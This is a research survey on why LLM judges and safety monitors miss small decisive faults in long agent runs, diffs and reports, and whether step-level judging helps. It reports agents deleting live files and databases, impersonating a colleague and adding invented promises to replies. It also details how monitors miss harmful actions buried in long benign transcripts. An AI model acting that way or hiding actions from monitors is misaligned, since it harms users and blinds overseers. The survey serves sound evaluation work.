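# How judges miss a small decisive part of a long output, and whether judging the parts helps

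## Long outputs, their judges and the part that decides

A long output from an AI system has many parts, and evaluating it means reaching a verdict on the whole. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, reading the results and choosing what to do next. A trajectory is the full record of the agent's run, made up of steps, and contains its reasoning, tool calls and their results in order. A coding model often delivers a diff, which lists every line that differs between two versions of a code base. Other systems write long reports, whose parts are sentences and claims.

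Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, gathered 2,518 agent runs from software repair, terminal work and bioinformatics. Runs in the first two fields averaged about 30 steps, and the longest went to 200. But the number of steps is a poor guide to how much happened. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with 201 logged events, in which an agent in a simulated software company had to get a repository's location from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and they ruined the run.

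### Who judges, and for what

A judge is any person or model that scores or classifies an output. People are slow judges. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents take turns on one task. Three experts marked the step at fault in each run. This took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their own annotations.

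Prompted language models now do much of the judging. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes the standard approach as showing the model two trajectories and asking which is better. The judge in *Counsel* (2026) instead assesses each of the agent's model calls separately, using only the information the agent had at the time. A reward model is a judge whose scores developers use in training, and a monitor is a judge that looks for harmful behaviour. Researchers have mostly validated prompted judges by their agreement with human preferences. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that this agreement shows whether a judge ranks outputs as people do, but not what the judge misses.

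Rahman and colleagues list the uses of such verdicts: debugging, evaluation, reward signals for training, choosing among an agent's candidate runs, and safety audits. Which mistakes are acceptable depends on the use. A developer looking for a bug wants to know where it is and can tolerate a few wrong guesses. A code reviewer gives a diff a single yes or no, and a wrong yes puts the faulty line into production.

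Holistic judgement gives one verdict or score to the whole output, while localized judgement gives separate verdicts on its parts. Localized judgement comes in three forms. A step-level judge assesses each step of a trajectory or chain of reasoning in turn, a span-level judge marks the exact words, sentences or claims that are wrong, and a diff-focused judge assesses only what changed between two versions.

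### Two running examples

Suppose an agent spends 200 steps repairing a data-analysis project. At step 137, while rebuilding the test environment, it deletes a folder that contains a link to the project's live files. The command follows the link and deletes those files too. The other 199 steps are sound, the tests pass in the rebuilt environment, and the agent's final message reports success.

This follows a real accident reported in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. An agent repairing software for stock-options data did most of its jobs well, but during one rebuild it mistook links for ordinary folders and deleted about 48,000 live files in under two minutes. It also wrecked the version history that might have restored them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a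 similar case in which an agent on a routine task caused a 30-hour outage.

The second example is a 1,200-line diff that moves an online shop's invoice code to a new database library. The old code checked that a visitor owned the invoice, but line 814 of the diff checks only that the visitor has logged in. Any customer can now read any other customer's invoices. The other 1,199 lines are correct, and no test covers this case.

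### Sums and weakest links

Some long outputs are worth roughly the sum of their parts. In a digest of a hundred unrelated news stories, one bad summary leaves the other 99 just as useful. Other outputs are only as good as their worst part. If each sound part scores 1 and each ruinous part scores 0, the mean is 0.995 for the 200-step run and 0.9992 for the diff. The minimum is 0 for both, and it is the better guide to whether to accept them.

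Errors in the same report often differ in how much they matter. A wrong date in a footnote does little damage, but a wrong dose in a treatment recommendation can make the rest of the report worthless. For agents, the task itself often means that one bad step fails the whole run. Wang and colleagues count a run as compliant only if it reaches the goal, every action lies within the agent's authority, and the required conditions hold throughout. Under that rule, one unauthorized action out of 200 makes the run noncompliant.

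Scoring a trajectory by its worst step is still too crude, because agents can recover from mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents that made a mistake still solved the task 72 percent of the time, usually because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. A judge that fails every run containing a bad step would reject all of these successful runs, even though the bad step didn't decide the outcome.

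### The counterfactual test

Zhang and colleagues give the word "decisive" an exact meaning. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory and $Z(\tau)$ for its result, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Take a failed run in which agent $i$ made a mistake at step $t$. Keep every step before $t$, replace the action at $t$ with a correct one, and let the later steps follow. Call the new trajectory $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if failure has turned into success:

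$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr).$$

The product is 1 when the original run failed and the corrected run succeeds, and 0 in every other case.

More than one step in a run can pass this test. Zhang and colleagues then take the earliest:

$$C(\tau) = \{(i,t) : \Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1\}, \qquad (i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t) \in C(\tau)} t.$$

In the first running example, step 137 is decisive as long as $Z$ counts the loss of live files as a failure, because the run would have succeeded with a delete command that skips links. The same idea applies to outputs without steps. A decisive fragment, such as line 814, is a small part of an output whose correction would change the right verdict on the whole.

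The earliest-step rule is a convention, and researchers have disputed it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and judged the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the run contained several separate attempts at the task, each of which could have its own error, and their experiments showed that quite different repairs could each make the same task succeed. Choosing the earliest step gives such a case a label but does little to establish blame. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead prefers the step that introduced an error over steps that passed it on. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) drops the replacement test from its definition and looks for the earliest step at which the responsible error enters.

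"Let the later steps follow" can also be read in two ways. Zhang and colleagues have the later actions adjusted "to ensure correctness". In *ReCast* (2026), the system itself runs again from the corrected step, and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) specifies that the agents keep the same policies, so they can still make mistakes. Rerunning the system is stricter and closer to what a developer wants to know. If the later actions are adjusted instead, an early repair gets credit for later corrections that nobody has shown would happen.

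In practice hardly anyone runs the test. The Who&When annotators read logs, following a guideline to pick the most serious mistake, with "some subjectivity" allowed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, observe that the field defines causes by counterfactuals but still mostly assigns them by reading transcripts. The judge in *Who Broke the System?* also reads transcripts, even though that paper defines causes by counterfactuals. Running the test properly is fiddly because it requires restoring the exact state of the agent's environment at step $t$. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots that matched by checksum, but the continuation still differed from the live run in 9 of 24 states, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed more often. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator.

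Ma and colleagues executed their repairs and turned between 18 and 28 percent of failed attempts into successes on two sets of web and research tasks. That figure is a weak guide to how many of the suspected causes were real. On the harder tasks, about 60 percent of the trials were inconclusive, often because the agent could not carry out the corrected instruction.

### Where the test breaks down

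Suppose the invoice diff contains a second bad line, which exposes the same invoices through the shop's mobile app. Either line alone is enough to make the diff unacceptable, so correcting only one of them leaves the leak in place. Neither line passes the test, so $C$ is empty and has no earliest member. *Who Broke the System?* defines its decisive step only for runs in which the set has a member.

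How often this happens is unclear. *CORRECT* (2025), which presents a method for finding decisive errors, calls runs with several errors uncommon. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs, and it recorded a second, causally independent fault that also reached the failure in 34 of them. In eight of those, the second fault was in the software around the agents. No human systematically checked the annotations, and a fault can reach a failure without being sufficient to cause it. The true share of runs with two faults that are each sufficient for failure is therefore probably below 34 in 95, but "uncommon" still looks optimistic. A natural fix is to define the fragment as the smallest set of parts whose joint correction changes the verdict, which can still be a very small part of the output, such as two lines out of 1,200.

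Omissions are a different problem because there may be no text to point at. For example, a programmer adds a new page to the shop and never writes the ownership check, but every line that is there is fine. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) has a category for this, where the agent knew about a behaviour but did not implement it. Fixing the omission means inserting code, and several places in the file might work equally well.

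Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service runs in which the agent often just stopped and handed the task back. They looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. For the rest, they marked the point where the agent gave up, which they call a convention. Their criterion is stricter than that of Zhang and colleagues, under which the step where the agent gave up could well qualify, because the run might succeed if that step were replaced with the next correct action. Points of no return were therefore rare in these tasks, but a different action might still have saved some of the other 530 runs.

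The formula applies only to runs that failed, so it doesn't cover harm that leaves the result unchanged. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The build succeeded and the benchmark counted the task as solved, so $Z = 0$ and no step can be decisive. Their audit flagged 65 unsafe actions across the runs they studied. None were necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, deliberately plants related faults that leave the agent's final reply unchanged. Step 137 in the running example is similar, since the tests pass. It counts as decisive only if $Z$ stands for the right verdict on everything the agent did, including what it did outside the task. This report uses $Z$ in that sense from here on, so somebody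 has to decide what counts as harm, which can't be settled by checking that the tests pass.

Harm can also build up over many steps that each look innocent. Suppose an agent may move no more than 10,000 euros a day and makes 41 transfers of 250 euros in one day. Cancelling any one transfer would bring the total back to the limit, so every transfer is a decisive error, and the earliest-step rule blames the first. With 60 transfers, cancelling one would still leave the total over the limit, so none is decisive. Neither result helps an investigator, and a judge that looks at each transfer separately would find nothing wrong. Gradual failure is common outside toy examples. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43 percent of the runs that failed their task. There may be no small set of corrections that would have saved such a run, and in that case it has no decisive fragment.

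### The argument for judging the parts

The case for localized judgement rests on four premises:

1. A small fragment decides the right verdict on some long outputs.
2. A holistic verdict responds less to that fragment as the rest of the output grows. This weakening is dilution.
3. A judge directed to the parts notices the fragment more often.
4. The gain survives the added false alarms, lost context and cost.

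The first premise is defensible as long as it keeps the word "some". The deleted files and the lost experiment are real cases. Researchers can also produce such outputs deliberately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a successor to Who&When with 12,326 labels, each from a replayed run with one injected error. Changing "some" to "most" would make the premise much harder to defend, given the 43 percent of failures without a turning point.

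The first premise does not imply any of the other three. A judge might read line 814 as carefully in a 1,200-line diff as in a ten-line one. Dilution would then not occur, and splitting the work would gain little. The fourth premise can also fail even where the third holds. If a step-level judge wrongly flags one sound step in a hundred, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 87 percent of sound 200-step runs ($1 - 0.99^{200}$). Judging parts separately can also remove context the judge needs. Line 814 is valid code, and a login check is reasonable in a web shop, so a judge that sees the line without the old check or the rule about who may read an invoice has no reason to flag it.

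## How to tell whether a judge noticed the fragment

A judge that flags a third of all outputs at random will flag about a third of the flawed ones, so its recall (the share of flawed outputs it flags) will be about 33 percent even though it noticed nothing. To learn whether a flaw affected the judge's decision, a tester has to know what the judge would have done without it.

The cleanest method is to take a sound output, plant one fault in it at a known place (an injected fault) and show the judge both versions. Write $J(x) = 1$ if the judge flags output $x$ and 0 otherwise. For $n$ faulty outputs $x_i$ made from sound originals $x_i^0$, recall $R$ and paired discrimination $\Delta$ are

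$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[J(x_i) - J(x_i^0)\bigr].$$

The false alarm rate $F$ is the share of sound outputs that the judge flags. Localization accuracy is how often the judge names the exact step or span at fault. A tester can compute it over all faulty outputs or only over those the judge flagged. The second method usually gives a higher score because it leaves out the faulty outputs the judge missed.

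Suppose three judges each see 100 faulty runs and the 100 originals:

| Judge | Recall | False alarm rate | Paired discrimination | Right step named, among flagged faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a third at random | 33% | 33% | 0.00 | 1 of 33 |
| Flags nearly everything | 95% | 90% | +0.05 | 19 of 95 |
| Flags sparingly | 40% | 2% | +0.38 | 30 of 40 |

The judge that flags nearly everything has by far the highest recall, but it would have raised 90 of its 95 flags even without the planted fault.

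Real judges differ in the same way. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 models on pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one with a bug, showing them one design at a time. GPT-4.1 flagged 98 percent of the buggy designs and Claude Haiku 5.5 96.5 percent. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 59 percent of the correct designs, against 2 percent for Haiku, so their paired discrimination was 0.39 and 0.95, respectively.

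If the test contains no sound outputs other than the originals, and each original is used equally often, $\Delta$ equals $R - F$, also called Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing judges by this difference. Unlike precision, the share of flags that are right, $R - F$ does not depend on the share of faults in the test set. It also gives the fraction of a real gap between two models that will appear in the judge's results. If one model misbehaves in 10 percentage points more of its runs than another, a judge with $R - F = 0.2$ will show a gap of 2 points.

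### A support desk with planted faults

Mohammadi built *trajectory-judge* around a simulated support desk for refund requests. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure: identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund the exact amount or escalate the case, and reply. A fixed script follows this procedure correctly in six steps. The refund tool pays out even if the agent hasn't checked eligibility, as a real payment system would, so a run can break the procedure and still end with the right refund.

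A program then makes one edit to a correct run and executes the altered calls again, so every tool result is genuine. There are six kinds of edit:

- looking up the order twice instead of reading the policy
- requesting the policy for an invented product code
- refunding without the eligibility check
- refunding the wrong amount
- stopping early
- adding an invented promise to the reply

The set has 400 runs, with 50 of each kind and 100 clean ones. The first four edits do not change the reply to the customer at all.

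One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, saw only the request and the reply. Its prompt included a warning that hidden steps are not evidence of a fault. A second judge used the same model but saw the whole run and had instructions to check each step in order. Mohammadi also tried a majority vote of three such checks, a smaller model, and a set of eight fixed rules.

| Judge | Recall | False alarm rate | $\Delta$, all faults | $\Delta$, reply unchanged |
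|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only, 14B | 61% | 33% | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| Each step, 14B | 86% | 0% | +0.83 | +1.00 |
| Each step, 14B, best of three | 84% | 1% | +0.81 | +1.00 |
| Each step, 8B | 99% | 100% | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Fixed rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 | +0.67 |

The reply-only judge had a recall of 34 to 76 percent on the four kinds of fault that never reached its input. Its verdicts followed the type of case. It flagged 23 of 34 sound refunds but none of the 50 sound runs in three of the four escalation scenarios. Subtracting the overall false alarm rate of 33 percent would not have exposed this. Wrong payouts can only occur in refund cases, where the judge flags most sound runs too. It flagged 73 percent of the 75 runs that paid out the wrong amount but left the reply unchanged. Subtracting 33 percent leaves an apparent +0.40, but the paired figure is exactly zero.

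Mohammadi later ran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Recall on those four kinds of fault fell to between 20 and 26 percent, while paired discrimination stayed at zero. Anyone tracking only recall would have reported a serious decline, even though the judge had never been able to detect the faults.

### What the judge sees and what the prompt asks

The two 14B judges differ in what they see and what they are told to do, so Mohammadi tested all four combinations. On the faults that leave the reply unchanged, telling the reply-only judge to check each step did not help ($\Delta = -0.01$). A judge that saw every step reached +0.69 when told to assess only the reply and +1.00 when told to check each step. When assessing only the reply, it still caught all 100 refunds made without the check or for the wrong amount, along with 32 of the 50 invented product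 codes but only 6 of the 50 redundant lookups. Judges needed to see the steps to detect any of the four kinds of fault, and the instruction to check each step helped with the two less obvious kinds.

A prompt change may raise recall only by making a judge more willing to flag, without making it better at noticing the fragment. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models classified texts, some of them written by AI, under prompts designed to bias their answers. The bias changed how readily the model said yes in all 14 usable comparisons, but it reliably changed how well the model told the texts apart in only three.

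Even with the steps in view and instructions to check them, the 14B judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises. Eight of those nine used the same sentence, about a voucher, and the judge missed 41 of the 42 promises that used the other three wordings. In one run, the reply claims to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge's prompt included the rule that replies may assert only what the tool results support, but it went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

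Sometimes the evidence a judge needs is outside the output. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was supposed to find the cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that its sources didn't give the cost, although one of them did. A judge that saw only this cautious answer passed it all three times, but flagged it when it could read the sources. On a larger set of claims, access to the source raised $R - F$ from 0.13–0.17 to 0.55–0.59 across three judges. The weakest judge with the source beat the strongest without it, even though their prices differed at least tenfold.

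Giving a judge more material does not always help. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) reports that hiding all raw tool output from a judge of agent runs had little effect on how well it discriminated between runs, while revealing the outcome had a large effect. Four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters added no detectable information about a run's hidden consequences beyond its outcome and cost, but a 32-billion-parameter judge did. Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge had an easier task, comparing six steps with a written procedure.

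That is the main reason not to apply Mohammadi's numbers to long runs. The study used one environment, two small models and scripted runs with a single fault each. Mohammadi also let the 14B model handle 60 cases itself. The fixed rules and an outcome check found 13 failures, all early stops. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 failed runs and 18 of the other 47, while the step-checking judge flagged 6 and 4. The difference in flag rate between failed runs and other runs is 46 points for the reply-only judge and 38 for the step-checking judge, so the large advantage of checking steps is gone. Thirteen failures of one kind aren't enough to rank the judges, especially when the same model did the work and judged it, but the advantage clearly depends on which faults occur.

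### How many alarms are real

A judge that raises no false alarm in 100 sound runs could still have a true false alarm rate of up to 3.6 percent, the top of the 95 percent confidence interval. That margin matters when faults are rare. If a share $p$ of runs is faulty,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

If 5 percent of 10,000 runs are faulty, the step-checking judge, with a recall of 85.7 percent, flags about 429 of the 500 faulty runs. With no false alarms, every flag is correct. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it also flags 95 sound runs, and precision falls to 82 percent. Precision is 69 percent at a false alarm rate of 2 percent and about 55 percent at 3.6 percent, where nearly half the flags would be false. The reply-only judge's precision would be 9 percent, compared with 5 percent for flagging every run. Lowering the upper limit on the false alarm rate to 1 percent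 would take about 370 sound runs with no false alarms.

High recall can't compensate for a high false alarm rate. *StepShield* (2026) tests detectors for rogue agents. Its pattern-matching detector has 86 percent recall but also flags 78 percent of sound runs. Because only 8.1 percent of runs are faulty, its precision is 8.9 percent, barely better than flagging runs at random. A language-model judge that flags 5.6 percent of sound runs reaches 60 percent precision on the same data.

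Faults can be much rarer than that in practice. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing it. If one run in 10,000 is faulty, and a judge has 85.7 percent recall and a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, only about 8 percent of the runs it flags will be faulty.

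Developers therefore have good reason to make their judges more lenient, but lenient judges can miss small faults. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. On a set of synthetic test cases, only 24 of 4,002 flags were right. The team required repeated runs to agree, changed some of the judge models and softened the instructions, after which 43 of 88 flags were right. For six of the 21 judges, the softer instructions required a failure to dominate the response, so one local instance was not enough. A judge following that rule would probably pass an output ruined by a single sentence. The team checked that severe failures still raised a flag, but only on deliberately unambiguous cases, which can't show what the rule lets through.

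### Where the faulty examples come from

Each injected fault has an exact label and a matching correct version, but injected faults may be easier to spot than real ones. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both kinds of bug, the 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 injected ones. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator looks odd, whereas the real bugs were in code that a model had generated to look right. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found the same pattern in scientific papers, where AI reviewers did worse on real mistakes than on inserted contradictions. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) still calls injected faults a valid substitute for real ones in many settings, but warns that they may over-represent simple arithmetic and logic errors. Recall on injected faults is therefore probably too high, by an amount that depends on the injector. In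 *FLAWS* (2025), errors written by GPT-5 were generally harder to find than those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The injection itself can go wrong. In Mohammadi's 75 wrong-amount runs, the reply still states the correct amount, which gives a judge reading the steps a second clue. When the 14B model ran the desk, its refund replies always stated the amount it had paid. Ballı (2026) reports in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* that a length limit cut one model's deliberately false answers to a few words without raising an error. When a fixed rule makes the edits, a simple text comparison catches such accidents.

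Another method is to pad a known bad transcript with harmless material, which changes the length but not the fault. Monitors miss more of the same actions after such padding. But the padding usually has nothing to do with the fault, whereas the earlier steps in a real run might explain or excuse a bad action. Unrelated padding may therefore make the action stand out more than it normally would, and the test would then understate the problem. Abrupt joins between the padding and the original could also confuse a judge, which would make the test overstate the problem. The tester also has to pad transcripts without a fault, since extra length might change how often the judge flags anything.

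Bugs mined from a project's history are real, but the list is never complete. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, and judged 37 of 40 sampled cases valid. They score a reviewer only by whether its top comments include the known bug, so a correct comment about another bug isn't penalized. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, also counted the unmatched findings. They collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects fixed over 18 months, and at most 8.1 percent of any AI reviewer's findings matched one. Yet a panel of AI judges confirmed 84 percent of the unmatched findings as real bugs, so treating every unmatched finding as a false alarm greatly overstates the number of false alarms. Recall was hardly more informative, because it correlated strongly (0.94) with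 the number of findings a reviewer produced.

Supposedly sound examples can contain bugs. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 27 rejections of supposedly correct patches and found that 18 named a real defect that the project's official fix also has.

### Noticing a fault and naming its place

Human annotation can cover natural failures of any kind, and people agree well on whether a run failed. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 89 to 99 percent of runs, depending on the agent. People agree much less on where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had students mark the root cause in natural failures averaging 156 steps. Two annotators chose the same step in 40 percent of cases and were more than 20 steps apart in 38 percent. A test that keeps labels annotators disagree on will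 sometimes mark a defensible answer wrong. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) keeps only the 86 of 110 coding runs in which at least two of three annotators chose the same step, which makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than the real task.

A judge can also locate faults well even when it can't tell which runs contain them. Mohammadi's 8B judge flagged 397 of 400 runs, so its verdict carried almost no information, but it named the planted step in 222 of its 297 detections. It could help a developer who already knows that a run failed. Other judges flag a faulty output without finding the fault. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74 percent of Mahmud's buggy designs but identified the real defect in only 41 percent, so some of its correct verdicts were made for the wrong reasons.

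In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent many times from different steps of 47 failed runs and measured how its chance of success changed. They counted the step with the largest drop as decisive. Four frontier judges gave 188 answers about where the runs went wrong, and seven of those answers named the decisive step. At about two thirds of the labelled steps, the agent's chance of success had not dropped. The two newest judges also reported a mistake in at least 8 of 10 successful runs. Those reports may be correct, because agents often recover from real mistakes, but they make a reported mistake a poor sign that a run failed.

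A human annotator flagged only one of the 10 successful runs, far fewer than the judges did. But the researchers tested 10 of the steps the annotator marked, and at 5 of them the agent's chance of success had not dropped. Shen and colleagues conclude that avoiding false alarms and finding the drop are "different abilities". The judges' score of 7 in 188 is probably too harsh, because the chance of success declined gradually in many runs, and the researchers made enough restarts to pin down both sides of the largest drop in only 13 of the 47 runs.

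## How often holistic judges miss it

A judge that reads the whole output has the best chance of understanding any part of it. Line 814 of the invoice diff looks wrong only when compared with the ownership check it replaced, and a bad command at step 40 of an agent's run may not matter if the agent undid it at step 45. A judge that gives a single verdict can also raise at most one false alarm per output, instead of one for every part.

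One reading is also cheap. Suppose a judge stopped after each of 200 equally long steps and reread everything up to that point. It would process

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 200 = \frac{200 \times 201}{2} = 20{,}100$$

steps' worth of text instead of 200. That is about a hundred times as much, before any savings from reusing earlier computation.

Holistic judges might also improve without any redesign, as models get stronger and reason for longer before they answer. They can already do very well on short runs. Mohammadi's step-checking judge read each six-step run in a single pass and caught every fault that left the reply unchanged. The case for breaking up the judging therefore depends on showing that holistic judges get worse as runs grow from six steps to 200.

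### Adding harmless work to a transcript

The most direct evidence comes from monitors of coding agents. The transcripts they classify often exceed 500,000 tokens (word fragments), while earlier tests of such monitors rarely went beyond 100,000. In 2026, researchers took transcripts in which an agent did something harmful and added up to 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work to the beginning. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for a single verdict on each extended transcript, using an instruction similar to Anthropic's for automated offline monitoring. The monitors missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts.

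That ratio is hard to interpret without the starting miss rate. If one monitor's miss rate rises from 1 to 30 percent and another's from 20 to 40 percent, the first has risen thirtyfold and the second has only doubled, but the second monitor misses more at both lengths. The researchers adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2 percent of clean transcripts, but they did not measure that rate precisely, so comparisons of one model at two lengths are more reliable than comparisons between models.

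Monitors missed even more when harmless work came both before and after the harmful part. With 500,000 tokens before the harmful part and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning caught only 5 percent of the harmful actions, not far above the 2 percent limit on false alarms. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less.

A second test avoided abrupt joins between transcripts by placing one short, obvious harmful action inside a genuine coding session. All three models again missed the action more often in long sessions than in short ones, and they did worst when it was in the middle. Models could identify these actions when the transcript ended immediately afterwards, so the misses evidently came from the amount of surrounding text rather than an inability to recognize a harmful action.

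The researchers tried four remedies:

- **More reasoning** usually raised recall. But GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget on the transcripts with added work in front, and Opus 4.6 did not use the extra budget it had.
- **Repeated checks during the run** helped, and more frequent checks helped more, because a harmful action is then still recent when the monitor next looks. The price is the rereading calculated above, and every extra check is another chance of a false alarm.
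- **Reminders** after each tool call to look for harmful actions helped with the obvious ones. They did not help with subtler ones that had 300,000 tokens of harmless work on each side.
- **Fine-tuning** GPT-4.1 on synthetic examples of up to 65,000 tokens greatly improved its results on a very similar test, but brought no statistically significant gain on the transcripts with added work in front. Training it to find violations in invented company approval logs made it worse on those transcripts.

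Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to spot out-of-place commands and little else, so it is unlikely to be a quick fix. The results do suggest that some of the loss comes from a lack of relevant training, which newer models may have received.

### The loss differs from model to model

These miss rates may not hold for the stronger models released since the tests. A general rule about length can't reliably predict the new rates either, because length affects models differently. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) gave seven monitors pairs of agent transcripts, ranging from 2 to 64 turns, and a rule for judging them. Average accuracy declined smoothly with length, but the whole decline came from Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, which lost up to 39 percentage points. The other five stayed flat or improved by up to 9 points. The two that declined had been nearly perfect on short transcripts, and nothing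 in those results predicted the drop. Finding out whether the newest models lose less accuracy therefore requires testing each one at the length at which it will work.

Length can cause false alarms as well as misses. *Paranoid Monitors* reports a test on artificially lengthened runs of a bank-transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. In contexts above 50,000 tokens, a monitor that first extracted the facts and then judged them raised the difference between the average scores for malicious and harmless runs from about 0 to more than 1.5.

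### Longer runs without padding

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested judges on agent runs whose length comes from the task. In their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, judges choose the better run in each of 1,171 pairs. Agents produced 70 percent of the runs naturally, and the rest contain deliberate changes. The best of 21 judges averaged 70 percent accuracy across seven categories, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

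Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for language models that read both runs together. It fell more gradually for reward models that score each run separately, perhaps because they read only half as much at a time.

The result above 32,000 tokens is shaky. The longest run in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens, including the tool descriptions, so only two long runs added together can pass that mark. Even in the category with the longest runs, a pair averages about 13,000 tokens, so the top group is probably small. Dilution also can't explain accuracy below 50 percent. If a flaw had no effect on the verdict, the judge would be right about half the time. Lower accuracy means the judge favors the flawed run for some other reason, unless the result is noise.

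Longer runs also tend to come from harder tasks. The hard multi-turn planning runs are about twice as long as the easy ones, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 64 percent on the easy pairs to 46 percent on the hard ones. But Qwen-Plus scored 68 and 69 percent on the same two sets, so neither length nor difficulty lowers every judge's accuracy. When runs were grouped by number of turns, accuracy was higher for medium-length runs than for short or very long ones.

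Wang, Hu and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes individually and found that judges often overlooked a final safety violation when it followed a series of successful, harmless turns. They call this pattern "compliance inertia". Under the benchmark's rules, a run's label depends on its worst unsafe episode, but the judges seem to have let good turns make up for a bad one. The case for localized judgement predicts this pattern, but the researchers don't report how often it occurred. The safety category has only 51 pairs, on which general-purpose models scored between 41 and 85 percent, with GPT-5 scoring highest.

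*TRAJDEBUG* reports that, averaged over seven models, judges' accuracy at naming the critical step also falls as failed runs get longer. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because longer runs contain more errors that could plausibly be the critical one. The paper's annotators found 381 local errors in 50 failed runs, an average of 7.6 per run, and only one in each run was critical. The number of errors grew with run length.

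### Long reports

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on written outputs in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, contains 1,944 judging tasks on research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. The outputs average about 9,250 tokens, compared with fewer than 500 in most earlier tests of judges. Human experts supplied the verdicts used to score the judges, which worked with or without scoring criteria and reference material. Across 32 combinations of model and setting, mean agreement with the experts was 56.4 percent, and the best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67.4 percent.

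These poor results mostly don't measure how often judges miss a small decisive part. Many of the tasks ask which of two outputs is better overall, and for creative writing that is partly a matter of taste. Declaring a tie when the experts had a preference also counts as an error, which can push scores below 50 percent.

The reasoning task comes closest to testing whether judges catch a small decisive part, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct. Judges averaged 55 percent on this task without a reference answer and 82 percent with one. The outputs were equally long in both conditions, so much of the error without a reference answer came from not knowing the right answer.

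Chen and colleagues then divided each dataset into quarters by output length and compared four of the stronger judges, giving them no references or criteria. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of the six datasets. On one set of research reports it peaked in the second quarter, on creative writing some judges did better with longer texts, and on medical reviews there was no clear pattern. Length may not explain the three declines, because longer chains of reasoning may come from harder problems.

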